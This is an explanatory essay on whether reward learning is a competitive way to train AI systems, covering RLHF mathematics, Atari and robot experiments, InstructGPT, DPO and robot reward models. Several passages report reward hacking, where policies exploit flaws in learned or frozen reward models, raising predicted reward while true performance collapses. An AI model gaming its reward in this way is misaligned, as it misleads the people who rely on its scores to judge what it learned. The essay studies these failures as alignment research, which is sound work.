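# Is Reward Learning a Competitive General-Purpose Way to Train AI Systems?

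## What reward learning is, and what it means for a training method to be competitive

Reward learning, also called reward modelling, is a way of training AI systems in which one model scores the outputs of another. Developers first train the scoring model, usually on people's opinions about which of two outputs is better. They then train the second model to produce outputs that score highly. The method grew out of research on video games and simulated robots, and became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

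Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, took up reward learning because it promised a way to train systems for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. They also worried that it might not be competitive. If the careful way of building an advanced system is slower or yields a worse product, developers who skip it will pull ahead. Alignment researchers asked in 2018 and again in 2020 whether reward learning could avoid this disadvantage, even for systems meant to do almost any task. Training methods have changed several times since.

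### Training on a learned score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. The system, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. After the policy acts, it receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature varies widely. After many attempts, it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is usually the whole answer, and the reward is a single number for that answer. One complete attempt at a task is called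 a rollout.

The thermostat's reward takes one line of code, but most useful tasks are harder to score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often has flaws that let the robot score well through behaviour nobody wanted, which is known as reward hacking. A person could score every attempt instead, but reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and the paper estimates that the amount of human feedback must fall by several orders of magnitude. Its solution is to have people judge a small sample and train a model to predict their judgments on the rest.

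The first step, then, is to fit a reward model to comparisons. A comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs is better; Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave these more easily than absolute scores. For language tasks the reward model is typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number, which makes it a scalar reward model. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to people's choices. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

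P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the predicted chance is 73%. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is for each comparison

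loss = −ln P(the answer the person chose)

If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is about 1.31, and the training step moves the two scores closer together. Repeated steps would eventually reverse their order. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. To account for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the predicted 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction at or below 95%, however far apart the scores are.

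The second step trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The usual objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state compactly, is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy π, and π0 is the policy before this stage of training. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π0. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as π comes to favour answers that π0 rarely gave. The number β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

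The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. The policy that best meets the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, so a smaller β gives score differences more influence. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1.0. With β at 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, it favours that answer by about 22,000 to 1. At that setting, even a small error in the scores can decide what the policy does. Optimising hard for an imperfect score can raise the score while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues later showed that a developer can train a policy on comparisons without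 building a separate reward model, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### Three places a score can come from

The second step does not depend on how the number is produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources now in use: a reward model trained on human comparisons, a language model that grades according to instructions, and a program that applies fixed rules.

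The program is the simplest of these. It compares a final answer with a known one, or runs tests on a piece of code. The result is a checkable reward, which researchers call a verifiable reward, and they call training on it RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The program typically needs the answer in a set format to find it, so developers often add a small separate reward for following the format. Fixed rules fail when a correct answer can take many forms, as with a mathematical proof. A developer can then have a language model write a grade for the response, given the question, the scoring criteria and, if there is one, the correct answer. A written list of criteria is called a rubric.

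These choices affect the speed of training as well as its quality. Ackermann and colleagues note that the KL penalty slows training and that some recent work with rule-based rewards omits it. Omitting it with a reward model or a language-model judge risks reward hacking, so learned rewards may need the penalty even if rule-based rewards don't.

Researchers disagree on whether a language model that grades by following instructions counts as reward learning. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for the same thing and counts it as reward modelling. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also classes judges that write critiques as generative reward models. Ackermann and colleagues reserve the term "reward model" for models trained on comparisons. Generative judges have also become harder to classify. According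 to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers first improved the prompts, then fine-tuned the judges on examples and preferences, and more recently turned to reinforcement learning. Even off-the-shelf judges have usually been trained for the task. Lambert observes that the leading language models are trained extensively as judges, because the laboratories need this ability internally and customers use it heavily.

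Whether reward learning is competitive depends partly on whether it includes training on the judgments of a language model that follows written instructions. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgment at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a language model's judgment at less than a cent. If instructed judges count, reward learning has cheap labels and covers a wide range of training. The argument against counting them is that reward learning was meant for goals that are hard to write down, while these judges apply a written standard. The argument for counting them is that an instruction such as "prefer the clearer explanation" only works because the judge has already learned from data, rather than from a programmer, what clarity looks like.

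Here, reward learning means training a policy on scores from a model that developers trained to judge. The judge's training data can come from crowdworkers, experts or another model. The judge can output a bare number or, like a generative reward model, write an assessment before giving a score. A prompted judge, meaning a general language model instructed to grade but not trained to, is a borderline case, so any conclusion that relies on prompted judges must be labeled as such. Checkable rewards are not part of reward learning.

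### The 2018 proposal

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed reward learning as a general way to align AI systems. They wanted a method that would keep working as systems reached superhuman performance and would be good enough in practice, even if it didn't solve every safety problem. They also required it to be "economical", meaning that training an aligned system should have no drawback in cost or performance compared with other ways of training, so that nobody would gain by leaving alignment out.

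The proposal assumes that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. In support of the first assumption, Leike and colleagues point out that most humans learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well at other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labelled data. If the second assumption holds, people can train systems to do things that they could not do themselves.

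The authors support the assumption about judging with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that this gap between finding and checking exists for a large class of problems. The authors concede that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as working it out. They say that also asking for an explanation restores the advantage, since an explanation is usually easier to assess than to produce.

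The analogy gives reward learning less support than it seems to. A short program can check the round trip, so a developer with that task doesn't need a learned reward. Reward learning is indispensable only for tasks that a person can judge but a program can't, and complexity theory offers much less insight into those. Whether judging such tasks is easier than doing them, and whether a model can learn to judge them, are empirical questions.

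The design puts the goal in the reward model and the behaviour in the policy. Leike and colleagues list four benefits of this separation that could help make the method economical. People do not have to give feedback on every action, which would be infeasible for algorithms that take weeks of real time to learn an Atari game. When something goes wrong, developers can find out whether the reward model was wrong or the policy failed to follow it. They can also switch to a better reinforcement learning algorithm without redoing the work on the goal. Finally, the algorithm handles credit assignment, so the user does not have to work out which of many earlier moves led to a good result.

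The separation also has drawbacks. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as considerably more complex than learning from examples, since it involves training several language models and generating new text throughout training, which takes significant computation. Leike and colleagues report that policies learn to exploit a frozen reward model, so people must keep supplying judgments while the policy changes. They name the amount of feedback as an open challenge, and call reward gaming, their term for exploiting errors in the reward function, possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They presented the approach as a research direction with no guarantee of success.

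### Two kinds of competitiveness

Whether a training method is economical depends on both the resources it requires and what it delivers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers these separately, comparing proposals on safety and on two kinds of competitiveness. Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could adopt it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Both are separate from safety. Hubinger illustrates why they still matter with the proposal to do nothing, which is safe in itself but does not reduce the danger from everyone else's systems.

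An invented case shows how the training test works. A developer is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, and building the next system takes twelve months. A safer training method makes the work take 20% longer. That adds 2.4 months, so 0.6 months of the lead survive. At 25% the lead would be gone. A method that merely doubled the length of one stage would cost the same 2.4 months if that stage took up a fifth of the schedule, and far less if it were a short one. (All this supposes that the competitor does not use the method. If both do, the gap between them stays roughly as it was.)

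This developer narrowly passes Hubinger's test but fails Leike and colleagues' test, which allows no drawback at all. The stricter test is appropriate if no developer has a lead, or if the leader is unwilling to give up any of it. Hubinger's is appropriate if the leader is cautious enough to give up some of its lead.

A method can be competitive on training but not on performance. Hubinger considers a narrow form of reward learning, where developers train a reward model and a policy for one problem and design the policy to halt when it meets inputs unlike those it trained on. Such a system might be cheap to build, but it would be useful only within its niche. Whether that is good enough depends on whether truly general systems turn out to be feasible and economically necessary.

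In Hubinger's analysis, training competitiveness for a single task depends on whether reward learning is an efficient way to train a system for one poorly defined problem. For a general system, the method has to work for one model that handles a whole collection of such problems, so success on a single task is not enough. With one task, a developer can keep collecting comparisons until the reward model is good enough, and can watch for ways the policy exploits it. With a broad collection, the amount of work depends on how well a reward model trained on some tasks can judge others. If each new task needs its own comparisons and repairs, the work grows with the collection. It grows much more slowly if a reward model that has learned to assess essays, code and legal advice is already fairly good at assessing a business plan. Some tasks will also be too hard for people to judge unaided. For those,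 the approach in both works is recursive reward modelling, in which systems trained by reward learning help people judge the next, more capable system.

### The rivals

A training method is competitive only relative to the alternatives. If no other method works, reward learning can be slow and expensive and still be the best option. Hubinger similarly argues that reinforcement learning in general may well cost more than training a model to predict text, but that the extra cost does not matter if predicting text cannot produce a powerful system.

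Imitation, the oldest alternative, trains a model to reproduce demonstrations of good work. Leike and colleagues thought it unlikely to stay competitive in the long run because demonstrations have to come from experts, while non-experts can often give feedback. They also argued that much of the thinking behind expert work isn't visible in what the expert does, and that even a perfect imitator would be no better than the people it imitates. Hubinger agreed that needing feedback instead of demonstrations is a major advantage for reward learning, but he was more hopeful about imitation. He expected that imitating human language would probably be competitive for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control.

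Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with demonstrations, but it uses them to infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. However, behaviour alone does not determine the reward. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. The method also relies on people demonstrating what they want, which can be a clumsy way to communicate. Leike and colleagues remark that it is easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it several days in a row in the hope that a machine will infer the preference. Hubinger thought the method could play a supporting role by providing an initial reward model that feedback could then refine.

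The third rival is the checkable reward, and earlier expectations about it are the most outdated. Leike and colleagues observed that games come with a score and most real-world tasks do not, and they counted software engineering among the tasks whose results are not easily measurable. Developers now routinely train language models on coding tasks by running the code the models write. Lambert describes modern training as a sequence that uses imitation to teach the format of an answer, human preferences for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and checkable rewards for subjects such as mathematics. In practice, reward learning therefore competes for a share of the training, and that share depends on how many of the tasks people care about a program can reliably check.

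## Games and robots: learning a reward from human comparisons

Games and simulated robots already come with a score, which makes them a convenient test of reward learning. Researchers can hide the score from a policy, train it on human comparisons, and then use the score to measure how much worse it does than a policy trained on the score directly. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, and provided the first evidence that reward learning was practical with deep neural networks.

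### The 2017 experiments

Three processes ran at the same time. While the policy trained on the reward model's scores, software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and sent them to a contractor. The contractor chose the better clip, called a tie, or answered "can't tell". The software discarded the "can't tell" pairs. The reward model trained on the accumulated comparisons, and the policy then trained on the updated scores. The reward model scores every step, and the sum of its scores over a clip replaces r(A) in the Bradley-Terry formula, so each comparison gives the model some information about every step in both clips.

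Each robot task took 700 human comparisons and each Atari game 5,500. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, or about five hours for a game. The policy took 50 million steps over the same run, which at 15 steps a second is more than 900 hours of play. Two clips of 25 steps for each of 5,500 comparisons come to 275,000 steps, so people judged about 0.55% of the policy's experience. (The current version of the paper says less than 1%; in the original conference abstract, Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1%.)

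Computing for an Atari run cost about $25, and the labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Both sums are small, but the labels would have more than doubled the direct cost of a run, when the game's own score was available for free.

On the robot tasks, the policies trained on human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. Christiano and colleagues also tried a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Policies trained on 1,400 of its comparisons did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. They suggest this is because the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, so the policy gets useful feedback earlier.

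The Atari results were more uneven. With the simulated rater, the policies for Beam Rider and Pong matched or nearly matched those trained on the game's score. The policies for Seaquest and Qbert approached that level more slowly, and those for Space Invaders and Breakout never reached it. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, but the Qbert policy trained on them never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the score. A policy that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learned almost nothing from the score, while the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

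None of this tests goals that are hard to state, since the contractors' instructions nearly spelled out the reward. For one robot, the researchers told contractors to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right. A better example is a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward for a backflip or demonstrated one. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and the evidence is a video, so the example shows that the method can teach such a behaviour but not how reliably.

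### Why the labels have to keep coming

For the Atari games, raters made the first 500 comparisons on clips of random play and the rest at a declining rate while the policy trained. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the start, the results were poor. Early clips show only clumsy play, so the reward model learns to tell bad play from slightly better play. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has compared, and the model's scores there are little better than guesses. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the model overrates. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. When labelling continues throughout training, raters see such behaviour soon after it appears and can mark it down.

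Even a good reward model can fail once labelling stops. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues took the reward model from a successful run of each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. None of these policies did significantly better than a policy whose reward model kept learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse, exploiting loopholes in the frozen model so that the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued, such drops in score were only temporary.

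A developer who has paid for a reward model therefore cannot count on reusing it for the next policy without paying for more labels.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

The 2018 study mainly aimed to combine comparisons with imitation. In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy that starts with random moves almost never scores, so a rater has nothing to choose between, and comparisons alone produced no progress. Ibarz and colleagues first trained each policy to imitate an expert game tester, using three to nine recorded episodes per game. They then improved it with up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a simulated rater. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and the demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Pong and Enduro, the policies outplayed people.

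The same learning algorithm, also starting from demonstrations, still did better in seven of the nine games when it trained on the real score:

| Game | Average score, learned reward | Average score, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
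| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues call this an unfair comparison because the true reward covers every step, while the human comparisons cover less than 1% of them. It is an unfair measure of how much the method learns per label, but a reasonable way to judge competitiveness, since a developer who has a score can use it at every step. Human comparisons also leave out information that a score contains. A rater who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same label as one who prefers 11 to 10, and the reward model struggles to learn how much better one outcome is than another.

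Real raters introduced further errors. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past and making an easy hit after the restart.

### Physical robots

A physical robot has no built-in score and cannot practise for 900 hours in a day. General-purpose robot policies are now usually vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Large ones learn from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, according to *RL Token* (2026). Training with learned rewards comes after that stage.

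In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2025) trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second model learned from these labels to predict how many steps remained until success. The system labelled an action positive if it improved that forecast by more than a set threshold, and negative otherwise. The developers trained the policy on both kinds of action with their labels attached, and gave it the positive label as input when the robots were in use.

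Both models had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the particular task. Box assembly then took two rounds of practice, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an expert could step in. On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures by about half. The starting policy's earlier training had already used the forecasts, so it was not a pure imitator, and it was better than one built by ordinary imitation. Folding T-shirts and shorts was a cleaner test because the experts made no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%.

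Amin and colleagues adapted both models separately to each task and practised on one robot design, so their results provide little evidence about transfer. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied transfer to new tasks. Its reward model learned from a small set of demonstrations and then scored task variations it had never seen. Training on those scores improved a real two-armed robot's policies fivefold without new demonstrations.

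Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) aimed for much broader coverage with Robometer, a reward model trained on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The model learned partly from comparisons, which the researchers generated by rule rather than collecting from human raters. The rules ranked an expert's attempt above a failure, the requested task above a different one, and a video played forwards above the same video partly rewound.

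They then used Robometer, without adapting it, to improve an imitation-trained policy called π0. Success rose from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task, after at most 45 minutes of practice, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the gain combines the effects of the practice and the reward. With the same learning algorithm, another reward model, RoboReward, reached 55% on the first task and 20% on the second. It often gave the top score for handling the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

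Robometer also transferred to new robots. The test used 976 recordings from three institutions, with six kinds of robot or hand, three of them absent from its training data. Its ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts scored about 0.65 for agreement with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A version trained only to predict progress, without comparisons or failed attempts, scored 0.31.

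An independent test was less encouraging. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best were good at judging finished attempts. The tenth of attempts with the highest final scores from Robometer contained about twice the share of complete successes that a random selection would. Judging attempts still under way was much harder, and no evaluator reliably detected when a robot lost progress. With a single camera, Robometer detected about 26% of such setbacks, and only 18% of the setbacks it reported were real. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model prompted with pairs of images, tracked gains and losses better overall than any specialised reward model. That result is evidence about prompted judges, the borderline case of reward learning.

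Frozen reward models are a danger outside Atari too. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training against one could raise the success rate and the rate of handling the wrong object at the same time.

### An addition to imitation

In robotics, learned rewards still supplement imitation. The policy learns most of its skills from demonstrations, and training with a learned reward then makes it faster and more reliable, much as in the 2018 Atari study. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, also describes reinforcement learning as a way to fine-tune these policies. Robot developers have collected demonstrations on a very large scale, although Leike and colleagues had doubted that imitation would stay competitive. Their doubt was more justified for the final improvements in performance, where practice with a learned reward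 roughly halved the failures that remained after training on demonstrations.

The method has proved quite general outside language. Christiano and colleagues used it with few changes on driving games, shooting games and walking robots, but they had to train a new reward model from scratch for each task. Learned rewards for robots long had the same limitation, and *RoboReward* (2026) notes that earlier work typically built one for a single robot setup. Training a separate reward model for each task or setup would take a lot of work for a general-purpose system.

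Robometer shows that one reward model can serve new tasks and robots without new human labels, at least for handling objects. Much of this breadth seems to come from the vision-language model it was built on. When its developers trained a network without this starting point on the same recordings, its rankings scored 0.01, no better than chance. Even if a reward model can recognise a folded towel on any robot, each robot must still learn a policy for folding it, because robots differ in their joints, grip and possible movements.

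## Language models tuned on human preferences, with and without a reward model

Reward learning has a much better starting point with a pretrained language model than with an Atari agent that begins by playing at random. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It can then often write a passable summary or answer, so reward learning only has to make its better answers more likely. Researchers at OpenAI tried this on summaries, and then on the full range of requests from their customers.

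### From summaries to InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The PPO models wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

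Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to almost anything a customer might type. They started from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters in its largest version, hired about 40 contractors, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
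2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the data came to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict them.
3. The policy answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. PPO trained it on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model that stage 1 produced.

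Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that led it to follow instructions. However, these figures include the gains from stage 1, in which the model learned to imitate the contractors' demonstrations. A better estimate of what the reward model added is InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on those demonstrations.

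Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 without human preferences, using FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks that mostly have easily scored answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that these tasks differed from what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

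Tuning also initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a decline an "alignment tax" and warn that developers may not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax. They reduced the declines on every benchmark they tracked by mixing in updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text. The model then surpassed GPT-3 on one benchmark but remained behind on translation and two reading tests. A larger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

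### Why pretraining made reward learning cheap

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at a million billion operations per second. Imitating the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the PPO run took 60, so tuning added about 1.8%. Ouyang and colleagues say the total cost of tuning, including data collection and experimental runs, was a fraction of GPT-3's cost. A developer with any reasonable lead could afford that, so the method easily passed Hubinger's test of training competitiveness. It came close to the stricter 2018 standard of no drawback, but missed it because some benchmark losses remained.

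The percentage is low partly because pretraining uses so much compute. But pretraining also leaves reward learning with less to do. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy started from random moves, which gave raters nothing to choose between, whereas a pretrained model's answers differ in useful ways from the start. The reward model also starts as a language model that can already process the text, so it only has to learn from the comparisons what people prefer.

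A good starting policy also makes the KL penalty more useful. Holding an Atari policy close to random play would stop it from learning, but a language model can improve a good deal while staying close to its starting point. Because the model stays close, old comparisons remain relevant for longer. This is probably why OpenAI could take most of its comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, while the Atari experiments needed new labels throughout.

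Pretraining also seems to have given InstructGPT breadth. More than 96% of the fine-tuning prompts were in English and few involved code, yet the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. Ouyang and colleagues support this with selected examples rather than measurements. They did measure whether the reward model could predict the preferences of new people. It predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose comparisons it was trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the reward model had little room to do better.

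### How DPO removes the reward model

Tuning with PPO took little compute but was awkward to run. To tune a model to write summaries, Stiennon and colleagues needed a policy, a reward model and a value function (a network that predicts the eventual score of an unfinished answer), all of the same size, plus the original model to compute the KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, avoids much of this. It starts from the same objective as PPO, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π0.

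The derivation begins with the policy that best meets this objective:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers to the prompt x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. To check that no policy does better, substitute this formula into the objective. For any policy π, the result is

β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. The formula has little direct use, however, because nobody can add up a term for every possible answer.

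The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π0(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

This expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it. The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β ln(π*(A|x) / π0(A|x)) − β ln(π*(B|x) / π0(B|x))

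Finally, DPO replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and uses the loss that would otherwise train a reward model. If d is the difference above, with the answer the person chose as A and the rejected one as B, then

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−d)))

At the start of training, π equals π0, so d is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one. Then d is 0.14, the predicted chance that the person prefers A rises from 50% to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63.

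Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO is equivalent to training with a reward model only if the best policy under the RLHF objective ranks the answers people prefer above the ones they reject. The DPO loss measures improvement relative to π0, so it can fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer. Suppose π0 is 1,000 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one. Doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected answer's lowers the loss as much as before, but the rejected answer is still 250 times as likely. Yang and colleagues report that real training often violates the condition for equivalence.

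### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO trains a model on a file of comparisons, using the probabilities that two versions of the model assign to the compared responses. It needs no separate reward model or value function, and the model generates no text during training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, concludes that DPO is more stable and takes less tuning, but that PPO with a reward model can do better when developers tune it carefully.

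The main disadvantage of dropping the reward model is that DPO in its basic form learns only from a fixed set of answers. As the policy changes, it starts to write answers unlike those in the set, and these go unscored. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a significant weakness of DPO. A reward model can score new answers as they appear by generalising from the comparisons it was trained on.

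In principle, a DPO-trained policy can also score new answers, because β ln(π/π0) is a reward. However, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separate preference model classified newly generated answers more accurately than the DPO-trained policy did, and gave probabilities closer to the true ones.

A separate reward model can also train many policies, whereas a DPO run produces only one. In Atari games, reusing a frozen reward model to train a new policy sometimes failed badly. With language models, developers now routinely download reward models built by others and use them to train their own policies, sometimes without collecting any new comparisons.

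### Fresh answers matter more than the algorithm

Early comparisons of DPO and PPO gave conflicting results. Rafailov and colleagues, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. They left open whether DPO suffers from overoptimisation. A year later, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two on the same data and base models. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

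These experiments changed both the algorithm and whether the policy learned from its own new answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two, starting every run from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. In online DPO, the current policy wrote new answers at every step, and in semi-online DPO, the copy of the policy that wrote the answers was updated only every few steps. The paper compared these with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average.

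For ordinary user requests, a publicly available reward model scored the answers. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO paired the best and worst answers to each prompt. Separate runs on mathematics used a program that checked the final answer.

| Training method | AlpacaEval (user requests) | Arena-Hard (user requests) | Math500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
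| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Offline DPO did much worse than online DPO and GRPO on all three benchmarks. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal, each scoring higher on one of the two tests on user requests, so most of offline DPO's gap came from not training on fresh answers. DPO can train on fresh answers as well as reinforcement learning can, but something has to judge them, and for open-ended requests that requires a reward model. Online DPO with a trained judge is therefore reward learning with a different update rule. It uses less computation than GRPO because it trains on two answers per prompt instead of a whole group.

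The results come from one starting model, and language models judged the user-request benchmarks. The reward model was biased towards longer answers, so answers grew longer during online training, although AlpacaEval corrects for length. Reward learning again damaged other skills. After online training on user requests alone, the Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of task together raised it to 57.3 and also improved the results on user requests. As with InstructGPT, mixing in other training reversed most of the losses from preference training alone.

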